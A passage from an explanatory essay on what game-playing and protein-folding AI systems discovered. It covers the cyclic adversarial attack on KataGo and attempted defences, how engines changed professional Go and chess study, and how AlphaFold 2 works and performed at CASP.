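
Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beat KataGo almost every time using only legal moves, even though it loses to amateurs. In ordinary self-play, a program learns to beat a copy of itself that keeps improving. This attacker instead played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

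The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker against the repaired version, and it found a much deeper weakness.

It first sets up a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a large connected ring of its own. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would see the danger in time to defend, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

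This "cyclic" attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo made 4,096 tries per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo plays far above the best human level. Even with ten million tries per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 36 games out of 50. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

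Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead big enough for a professional to beat any opponent. Others have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

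Players had used KataGo for analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Machine learning thus found an attack that people had missed, although they could learn it from a few game records.

### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu's team responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with cyclic groups. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again when the researchers trained it further against the new KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. For one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender against each other over nine rounds.

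| Version of KataGo | New attack | KataGo's tries per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, with more such training | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with further positions added | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately from the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
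| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. More search helps KataGo against most of these attacks. The cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The defences also made attacks harder in some settings, but none removed the weakness.

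The other defence tested whether convolutional layers, which work locally, caused the vulnerability. All the vulnerable programs used them, so the researchers built a Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached professional strength but also lost to cyclic attacks. Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the cause on its own, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play.

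In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after starting each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He won the second game through careful endgame play. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the deciding game was mainly a contest over territory, without fierce fighting. In ordinary play, the best human needed a head start even against a restricted KataGo, whereas Pelrine, using the cyclic attack, could win even after giving KataGo a far larger one.

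### What the failure implies about KataGo's grasp of Go

The failure concerns whether a group of stones will live or die, one of the most basic questions in the game. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Some apparent eyes are false, meaning the opponent can eventually force the group's owner to fill them. Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself, because two apparently false eyes may keep such a group alive.

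Wu thinks KataGo relies on patterns of this kind, which are right in nearly all the positions it trains on but wrong for rare loops. The result of training it on more examples supports his view. KataGo came to judge most cyclic positions correctly, but attackers kept finding loops of a different size or with a different group inside. To a human, these variants look much alike and are no harder to defend against. A person usually learns the principle from a few examples and can apply it to any loop. KataGo behaves more as if it had learned to handle only loops close to those it has seen.

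Self-play does little to correct such an error, because the opponent makes it too. If both sides evaluate an endangered ring as safe, the ring's owner often goes on to win, and the network learns from the result that the position was good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checked its own AlphaZero-style training against perfect play and found the same problem. Players sometimes won from lost positions because their opponents failed to take advantage.

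This weakness does not make the new joseki doubtful, because they came up repeatedly in self-play against an opponent that gained by refuting them, whereas large rings are rare. KataGo's favourable evaluation of move 37 also concerned an early position, before any large ring had formed. Its evaluations are least reliable in positions that its own games almost never reach, and many of those can remain untested even after tens of millions of games of self-play.

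## What Go and chess experts learned from the machines

A corner sequence that works for AlphaGo Zero might be useless to a person if its value depends on follow-up moves that only a program can find. Professionals who copied it would then play no better than before, and perhaps worse. Their play since 2016 is therefore a further test of what the machines found. If the new moves were sound, people who studied them should make different and better moves than their predecessors.

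### Did professionals' moves improve?

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They graded each move by comparing the player's estimated chance of winning after it with the chance after the move a superhuman program would have made. For example, with invented figures, if the program's move gives the player a 52 per cent chance and the player's own move gives 49 per cent, the player's move falls three percentage points short. The grading took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move.

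The quality of the moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. The team also found that novel decisions, meaning those that had not occurred in earlier games, became more common. For decades before AlphaGo's victories, new moves were on average worse than known ones, but afterwards they added more to the quality scores than known moves did, according to Scientific American. This change suggests that the known moves were less good than players had believed.

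Scientific American reports that the researchers estimated how much of the change could be due to players memorising the engines' moves. They concluded that memorisation could not explain all of the improvement in quality and was "unlikely" to explain the rise in novelty.

This separates recall from thought better than it separates human ideas from machine ideas. The team judged novelty against earlier human games, so the first professional to play a move an engine had suggested the night before would get credit for a novel decision. A player can also learn a general lesson from an engine, such as when an early corner invasion is worthwhile, and apply it in a position the engine never showed. The resulting move is only partly the player's own idea, even though it was not memorised.

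The size of the improvement is also in dispute. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, argues from experience as a competitive Go player that the team's own data point to a minimal effect on human performance. Both readings can fit the same data, because with millions of moves even a very small average gain can be statistically significant. Results between professionals cannot settle the matter, because if they all study the same engines and improve equally, they will beat each other as often as before.

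### New openings, and fewer of them

The change is easiest to see in the corners of the Go board. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and compared play before and after February 2017, when the engine Leela became the first program far above human level that professionals could use. Professionals had never had access to AlphaGo.

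| Measure | Before Leela | After Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pattern that became the most common | almost 0% | up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Concentration index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |

The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns. If players used 200 patterns equally often, each would have a share of 0.005, and the index would be 200 × 0.005², or 0.005. An index of 0.05 corresponds to 20 equally common patterns. By this measure, the variety of corner openings fell by 90%.

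Professionals quickly stopped playing the old favourites, and four of the five patterns that became most common had been rare before. Choi and colleagues found that the new patterns are fairer to both players, judging by an engine's estimates after each move. These patterns fit the scale's third step, departure from human practice, well. Any professional could have played them, but hardly anyone did in 14 years of records, and players adopted them soon after engines became available. Fashion alone probably doesn't explain the change, since top players compete for large prizes and their opponents can use the same engines to look for a refutation.

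Play can become both more novel and less varied, because novelty is measured against past games and variety among games of the same period. If all professionals switch to the same new opening, their games differ from earlier ones but resemble each other more. Players can still produce novel moves later in the game, where preparation runs out. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on these later stages.

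The best players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those started by the top tenth of professionals, up from about 4 per cent in 2003. For the bottom tenth, the share was 52.6 per cent. Choi and colleagues think this is because engines do not explain their moves, so players need great skill to understand a suggestion and continue correctly. But top players may also have more reason to copy, because strong opponents punish an inferior opening more reliably. Game records cannot show how well players understood the moves they adopted.

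The study may also miss some of the variety that engines introduced. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says the main lesson from AI was that a player can break off almost any corner pattern early if the rest of the board justifies it. When one player does this and the other continues in the corner, the moves there no longer alternate, and Choi and colleagues excluded such sequences. Their figures are strong evidence that players converged on the same eight-move sequences, but weaker evidence that whole openings became equally uniform.

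### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

Chess players first learned from AlphaZero by reading its games. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan identified patterns such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board, with moves like a4 and h4. But someone reading the games may overlook an idea that people have no name for.

Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) therefore searched inside AlphaZero's network. They define a concept as a direction in the network's internal values, meaning a weighted sum of those values that is high in some positions and low in others. This is a much weaker requirement than the four-step scale sets for a new concept, because such a direction might represent a familiar plan in unfamiliar circumstances.

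To find a direction, the researchers compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one it rejected. They then used convex optimisation, a method for finding the best solution within given constraints, to look for a direction that scored the preferred line higher while drawing on few internal values. Suppose a network has three internal values, which are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the preferred line and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the rejected one. The first value is enough to separate the two lines, so the direction can ignore the others. A direction that works in many positions may correspond to a reason for AlphaZero's choices.

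Many directions found in this way could be accidental or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training another chess program on examples of it and checking whether the program then did better on further examples. They tested whether the concept was new by checking whether it contained information missing from human games. Like any search through records, the second filter misses ideas that players had but never used.

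For each concept that passed, the team picked puzzles that illustrated it and used AlphaZero's moves as the solutions. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess player's account of the research, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held a world title, though Hou's was the women's championship and Vachier-Lagrave's was in blitz, a very fast form of chess.

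All four grandmasters did better after studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept, which is fair. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and each was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in 16. They might also have improved because they got used to the kind of puzzle, or because the later puzzles were easier. Ruling out these explanations would take a comparison group that studied ordinary positions, and four people are too few to split into two useful groups.

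The correct answers in the study were the moves AlphaZero had chosen, so the scores show that the grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but not whether they won more games. Even so, players at this level have little left to learn from other people. If a few examples helped them solve positions they had not seen, they had probably learned something more general than a list of moves.

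Research also suggests that strong chess programs do not organise the game entirely as people do. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Those layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may just rearrange familiar information into a form better suited to choosing a move, so the drop alone does not show that grandmasters have anything new to learn.

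### What players took over, and what they miss

Shin Jin-seo, who beat KataGo with a two-stone head start in July 2026, is the best-known player trained with engines. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), he works with AI for more than ten hours a day, and 37.5 per cent of his moves match an engine's recommendation, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent. The other 62.5 per cent will include mistakes as well as moves about as good as the engine's choice, so the figure does not show how many are good ideas of his own.

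Shin's match against KataGo showed both the use and the limits of preparation. In the first game, which Shin lost, KataGo's first move was a rare approach to a corner. He said afterwards that all his preparation had been useless and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart.

In the second game Shin chose the "flying knife", a long and complicated corner sequence. 羊城晚报 explains that he wanted to fill as much of the board as possible early on, leaving KataGo less room to overcome his head start. Morse points out that the sequence would be extremely hard for anyone seeing it for the first time, and that KataGo's design doesn't account for an opponent who has memorised it. Shin had memorised the right replies by studying with KataGo, and he won by 4.5 points.

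Shin won the third game by 11.5 points after starting with a lead of about 18.5, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Morse believes Shin deliberately gave up some of the lead to keep the position simple. Morse says another engine, FineArt, wins about 90 per cent of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. A player with a 10 per cent chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3 per cent of the time. But Shin had far more time to think than professionals have in those casual games, and Morse suspects the organisers had turned down KataGo's special settings for handicap games. The result is impressive, but it cannot measure how much a decade of engines has raised human strength.

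Morse also describes what players have not been able to learn from the machines. In his opinion, Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games but was worse at judging the positions they led to. Shin might see two lines that both seemed to win by about eight points and have no way to tell which was better. A player can memorise the flying knife or learn a principle for choosing between openings, but KataGo's judgement comes from a large network whose workings nobody can put into words.

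Some professionals therefore copy engine moves without understanding them, according to *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026), which reproduces a feature by Michelle Kim for MIT Technology Review. Morse believes that memorising exact sequences matters less than it did before AI, because players can work from opening principles instead. He says he does not know well how the very best professionals study, so Kim's interviews are better evidence about them.

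His own way of studying shows how a player can use an engine to work out explanations it doesn't give. He predicts, for example, that a certain change will improve KataGo's estimate by half a point, then tries it. If the estimate drops by three points instead, he revises his theory and tests it again. Testing ideas this way used to require access to much stronger players, most of whom live in Asia. He finds that weaker players more often look up the engine's move first and treat it as the answer, so they have no theory of their own to test.

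Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his match with AlphaGo, sees gains and losses. At an event in September 2026, he said that he and Shin Jin-seo were as far apart in strength as heaven and earth (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). He added that Go had shown how quickly people improve when they understand and learn from AI.

But Lee had learned Go as an art. *Article*, a thread on a computer-chess forum (smatovic, 2026), reproduces his remark to Kim that "Go has become a mind sport." Lee compares the new style of play to copying from an answer key. Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* quotes a related question from his book: "What is the role of a pro in a game with a predetermined answer?"

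The Go engine KataGo does not always find the best move, though one exists in principle for every position. According to Morse, Shin Jin-seo sometimes says in commentaries on his own world championship games that a move KataGo recommends is an error, and gives the move he believes is correct.

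## AlphaFold: predicting the shapes of proteins

A predicted protein shape is easier to judge than a Go move, because a laboratory can determine the protein's real shape, while nobody can work out the best move for certain. DeepMind was already considering predicting protein shapes by the end of the Seoul match, where a film crew recorded Hassabis telling Silver "we can solve protein folding", according to Fortune (2020). Its program AlphaFold won the field's blind contest in 2018. A redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, won again in 2020 with predictions that often matched laboratory structures in accuracy. The work earned Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

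### Proteins and the folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists call each link a residue, and they call the order of the residues the sequence. Most chains fold into a characteristic shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on, and a drug may work by blocking that pocket.

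Protein sequences are easy to obtain from genes, but determining a single structure can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes AlphaFold 2, reports known structures for about 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known sequences. Laboratories deposit the structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

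The "protein folding problem" covers both predicting a protein's final shape from its sequence and explaining how the chain folds into that shape. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but does not simulate the folding, and the order in which it builds a prediction need not resemble what happens in a cell.

### How evolution reveals which residues touch

One approach to prediction was to simulate the forces between atoms, but this took too much computing for all but small proteins. Another was to start from the known structure of a related protein, which worked only if someone had determined one. In 1994 researchers proposed using related proteins whose structures were unknown.

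Related proteins in different species usually keep much the same shape even as their sequences diverge. A multiple sequence alignment lines up these sequences so that matching positions fall in the same column. The invented alignment below shows two short stretches of one protein in eight species, with one letter per amino acid.

| Species | Position 11 | Position 12 | Position 13 | Position 58 | Position 59 | Position 60 |
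|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | K | S | V | E | L |
| 2 | G | K | T | V | E | L |
| 3 | G | K | S | I | E | L |
| 4 | G | K | T | I | E | L |
| 5 | G | E | S | V | K | L |
| 6 | G | E | T | V | K | L |
| 7 | G | E | S | I | K | L |
| 8 | G | E | T | I | K | L |

K (lysine) carries a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one. Wherever position 12 has K, position 59 has E, and wherever position 12 has E, position 59 has K. Opposite charges attract, so these two residues probably touch in the folded protein, although they are 47 places apart on the chain. A mutation in only one of them would put two like charges side by side and weaken the fold, and a mutation in the other would repair it. Biologists call this pattern coevolution. Position 13 also varies, but independently of position 12.

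A simple measure of the connection is mutual information:

I = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a) is the share of species with amino acid a at one position, p(b) is the share with b at the other, and p(a,b) is the share with both. The sum runs over all the pairs that occur. At positions 12 and 59, half the species have K with E and the other half have E with K. By chance, each pair would occur in only a quarter of the species, so I is 2 × 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 1. At positions 12 and 13, each of the four pairs occurs in a quarter of the species, as expected by chance, so I is 0.

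Real alignments are harder to read because residues can vary together without touching. If residue 12 touches residue 59, and 59 touches residue 90, then 12 and 90 may also vary together. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that methods from about 2010 onwards dealt with this by considering all pairs at once. For years, only about 20 per cent of the most confident predictions of contact between distant parts of a chain were correct. The best groups reached almost 50 per cent in 2016 and about 70 per cent in 2018, when they began to use neural networks.

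The 2018 AlphaFold belonged to this line of work. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, its network used the alignment to predict the distances between residues, and a separate procedure then gradually adjusted the chain's shape to fit those distances.

### AlphaFold 2, step by step

AlphaFold 2 produces the structure within the network, so training can adjust every stage to improve the final shape. The program first searches databases for relatives of the input sequence and lines them up. The team built one of these databases, which covers about 2.2 billion sequences, to help fill gaps in the public ones. If the Protein Data Bank holds structures of related proteins, the program can use a few of them as templates.

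The network keeps two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The pair table has a cell for every pair of residues in the target protein. Each cell contains a list of numbers, and training determines what they represent. In the pair table, they come to describe how the two residues are positioned relative to each other.

The Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, refines both tables. To carry information from the alignment to the pair table, each block multiplies the numbers at two positions within every sequence and adds up the products. In the invented alignment, suppose K and S count as +1, and E and T as −1. The product for positions 12 and 59 is −1 in all eight species, so the sum is −8. For positions 12 and 13, the products add up to 0. Coevolution therefore leaves a strong signal in the cell for residues 12 and 59. The real network uses many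 learned numbers for each position, so it can detect much subtler patterns.

The pair table must also describe a shape that could exist. If residue 12 is 5 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) from residue 59, and 59 is 4 ångströms from residue 90, then 12 and 90 can be at most 9 ångströms apart. Each block therefore updates the cell for a pair of residues using the cells that link each of them to a third residue. The pair table also influences how the block processes the alignment, so an early guess about the shape can change which evolutionary patterns get the most weight.

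The structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid piece and starts with all the pieces at the same point, facing the same way. Over several rounds it moves and turns them into place. Neighbouring pieces need not stay connected during these rounds, so the module can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. Small networks then set the angles of the side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. A final physical calculation corrects unrealistic bonds, but Jumper and colleagues found that it did not make the predictions more accurate.

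The network then runs again with its output as additional input, a process called recycling. With three repeats, a prediction passes through 192 blocks. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted shape after each block. The prediction for LmrP, a bacterial protein, reached its final shape within the first few blocks, while the prediction for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, kept changing until nearly the end.

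Finally, the network gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the predicted distances between nearby atoms match those in the real structure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* gives the usual bands: 90 or more is very high confidence, 70 to 90 is high, 50 to 70 is low, and below 50 is very low. Across 10,795 protein chains, the score and the true accuracy had a correlation of 0.76, so the score is a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy.

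### What the network trained on

The training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, up to April 2018. The main measure of error lines up the predicted and true structures on one residue, calculates how far every atom is out of place, and repeats this for the other residues. The network also had to fill in hidden letters in the alignment. This task rewards it for detecting which positions vary together, without anyone giving it a formula such as mutual information.

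The team then used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences and kept the confident predictions. They trained a new network with three-quarters of its examples drawn from these predictions and the rest from laboratory structures, which improved accuracy considerably. AlphaGo Zero also learned from data it had produced itself, but each game had a clear winner under the rules of Go. The only check on AlphaFold's extra examples was the first network's confidence in its predictions.

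### The blind contest

Some early claims of success in structure prediction may have come from researchers who already knew the structures. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years, laboratories provide sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published. Research groups usually have three weeks to send in their models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the laboratory structures, without knowing which group made each model.

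The main measure is the global distance test, or GDT-TS:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

P₁ is the percentage of residues that lie within 1 ångström of their true positions when the two structures are superimposed, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A model with 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent at the four distances scores 83.75. A score of about 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Google DeepMind (2020) cites Moult's informal view that a score of about 90 is competitive with laboratory methods.

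CASP also ranks groups by adding up their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is above the average for the same protein. The 2018 totals below come from *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, and the 2020 totals come from CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment*. The comparison on difficult targets comes from *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021).

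| Year and measure | AlphaFold | Closest competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, total z-score on the hardest targets | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| 2020, total z-score on all targets | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| 2020, median error in the position of the backbone | 0.96 ångströms | 2.8 ångströms |
| 2020, average GDT-TS on 38 difficult targets | 84.6 | 66.5 |

The last figure in the table combines the best models from all the other groups, so AlphaFold 2 was well ahead of the rest of the field combined. Its median GDT-TS over all targets was 92.4. The z-score totals for the two years cover different kinds of target, but other figures also show that the lead grew. In *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Jumper said that AlphaFold had led the next-best team by about six points on the hardest proteins in 2018, and by 25 in 2020. The runner-up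 in 2020 was David Baker's group at the University of Washington.

The 2020 results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unnamed group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues offered a test whose answer could not have been copied, because nobody had it. For almost a decade, Lupas's team had been unable to work out the structure of a protein from a microbe's membrane. They had X-ray measurements of its crystals, but needed a sufficiently accurate model to supply the missing information. AlphaFold 2's model was accurate enough, and they soon worked out the structure.

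Some of the remaining disagreements with experiment may not have been AlphaFold's errors. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' account of the 2020 contest, describes one protein for which the best predictions fit the raw laboratory data better than the laboratory's own structure did.

### Did AlphaFold solve the folding problem?

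Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the problem of computing a structure from a sequence "is solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins". ("Ordered" excludes proteins and parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.) Lupas and colleagues agreed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shape of most single proteins, but pointed out that a protein's sequence also determines how it folds, how it moves and which partners it binds, and that AlphaFold 2 did not cover these.

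Critics pointed out that AlphaFold uses an alignment of related sequences, whereas a real protein folds without one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that this dependence had shrunk. Among the hardest targets in 2016 and 2018, the best predictions were clearly worse for proteins with few known relatives, but in 2020 they were not. A larger test by Jumper and colleagues partly supports the critics. Accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, though having more than 100 brought little further benefit. When the team removed two large databases, mostly of sequences from environmental samples, the average score on the CASP proteins fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, so AlphaFold needs evolutionary evidence much more for some proteins than for others.

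Other critics held that a solution must include the folding process. This view goes back to a 1968 argument that a protein chain has too many possible shapes to try them all, so it must follow a particular path. If each of 100 residues had only three possible positions, the chain would have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the argument fallacious, because a chain's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards the final shape. They add that researchers have designed many proteins without planning a folding path, and that these proteins fold correctly. This is a good reason to think that a program can predict shapes without knowing the path, but it does not explain how any particular protein folds, and neither does AlphaFold.

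A related complaint is that nobody understands how the network gets its answers. Lupas and colleagues dismiss as semantics the idea that a solution requires understanding. Their view is reasonable for a biologist who needs a structure to design a drug, but less so for one who wants to know why a sequence folds as it does. In Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024), the structural biologist Paul Adams says that "AlphaFold changed everything and nothing". According to the article, such tools cannot simulate how proteins change over time or behave inside a cell.

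### AlphaFold 3 and the contests since 2020

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It relies less on processing the alignment than AlphaFold 2 did, and it replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the randomness in steps to produce a structure.

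AlphaFold 3 was only slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting the shapes of proteins on their own. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* compared the two on 12 single-chain proteins from the 2024 contest, CASP16. AlphaFold 3 averaged 83.8 on the GDT scale and AlphaFold 2 averaged 82.5. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found AlphaFold 3 slightly better for protein complexes, in which several chains join together, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated very many candidate structures.

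Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, report that the contest's best models got the fold of every individual protein right, and they call this part of the problem nearly solved. Most groups built their methods on AlphaFold 2 or 3, and the best ones improved the alignments or fed in selected parts of the sequence. Choosing the best of several candidate models remained a common weakness. One target, a fragment of a bird virus protein, had apparently changed shape when it was cut out, and most models missed the change.

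Complexes were much harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 per cent of the targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, and each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of such targets. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* says the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau". The organisers therefore aimed the 2026 contest at weak areas, such as antibodies, RNA and proteins with few known relatives.

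The results of CASP17 came out at the end of November 2026. Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes involving antibodies. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. Xinhua's information comes from the supercomputer centre and includes rankings but no scores, so it doesn't show whether anyone has moved beyond the plateau of 2024.

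### What kind of novelty is this?

AlphaFold predicts shapes that already exist in nature, so a correct prediction is more like a measurement than an invention. Such a prediction does not depart from human practice as move 37 did, because biologists had not considered the right structures and rejected them. It is also not a new concept, since biologists already knew that the answer would be a set of atomic positions.

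AlphaFold's success on CASP proteins cannot be explained by retrieval in the strict sense, because their structures were not public. Recombination is the closest step on the scale, because AlphaFold combines evidence from related sequences with patterns it learned from known structures. Separate tests are needed to establish how much it recalls those structures and how much physics it has learned.

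People knew that a protein's sequence determines its structure, but half a century of work had not produced rules accurate enough to compute the structure from the sequence. AlphaFold's parameters now hold a good approximation of this mapping, though nobody can write it out as a set of rules. Lupas and colleagues suspect that the problem may have been too hard for the human mind, and think that training the whole network at once helped by removing human bias. The long history of failure supports the first idea, but people might still have found better rules eventually.

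AlphaFold relied largely on human ideas and data. Researchers had proposed using coevolution in 1994, and thousands of laboratory scientists had filled the Protein Data Bank. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that DeepMind's 2018 methods built directly on ideas from other CASP groups. After that contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi proposed training a network all the way from sequence to structure, as AlphaFold 2 later did. DeepMind's researchers, not the network, designed the important inventions added in the 2020 system, such as the updates based on triangles of residues. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes another network that used related ideas and had come close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy by July 2021.

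In 2020 no refined model came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly, which showed that CASP's organisers had been wrong about the limits of methods based on data. They had added a category for refining models in 2008 because they believed that such methods would stop improving and that only detailed calculations of the forces between atoms could go further. Relying on data was the closest AlphaFold came to departing from human practice, and the people who built the system chose that approach.

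Databases of protein sequences and structures still matter to much newer systems. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well AI agents that write and run their own programs could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to these databases and much worse without it.

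## Did AlphaFold learn physics or recall known structures?

AlphaFold accurately predicted CASP protein structures that had not been published, so it was not simply copying them. But this does not show what the network learned from the Protein Data Bank. It may have learned roughly how physics makes a chain fold, or it may have stored many known shapes and learned to match new sequences to them. Either would give good predictions for ordinary proteins. The difference shows up in proteins unlike the training data, for which predictions are most useful to biologists and hardest to check.

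### What each hypothesis predicts

A protein normally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, and that energy depends on its sequence and the arrangement of its atoms. If AlphaFold learned a rough energy function, it should tell a good structure from a bad one even without information about related proteins. Its predictions should also change when someone ruins the chemistry of a binding site. For a protein with two stable shapes, it should rate both highly.

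If AlphaFold depends on recall, its accuracy should fall as proteins become less like those it was trained on. It should also sometimes predict a shape from its training data when the evidence supports a different one.

A network could predict an unfamiliar shape with very little physics and no memory of anything similar, because coevolution in the sequence alignment reveals which residues are in contact. Success on a new kind of fold is therefore evidence against recall, but it does not show that the network learned physics, which has to be tested without the alignment.

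### Ranking structures without an alignment

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) ran such a test on AlphaFold 2 in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They suspected that the network had learned to score shapes but still needed the alignment to find the right one, because a chain has far too many possible shapes to search. The learned score would be like AlphaGo's value network, and the alignment would narrow the search as its policy network does.

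They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence, no alignment, and a candidate structure, or decoy, in the slot meant for the structure of a related protein. They deleted the decoy's amino acid letters and most of its side-chain atoms, so that these could not give away the match. AlphaFold then produced its own structure and two confidence scores: pLDDT, which concerns local detail, and pTM, which concerns the overall shape. The researchers scored each decoy as

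score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output).

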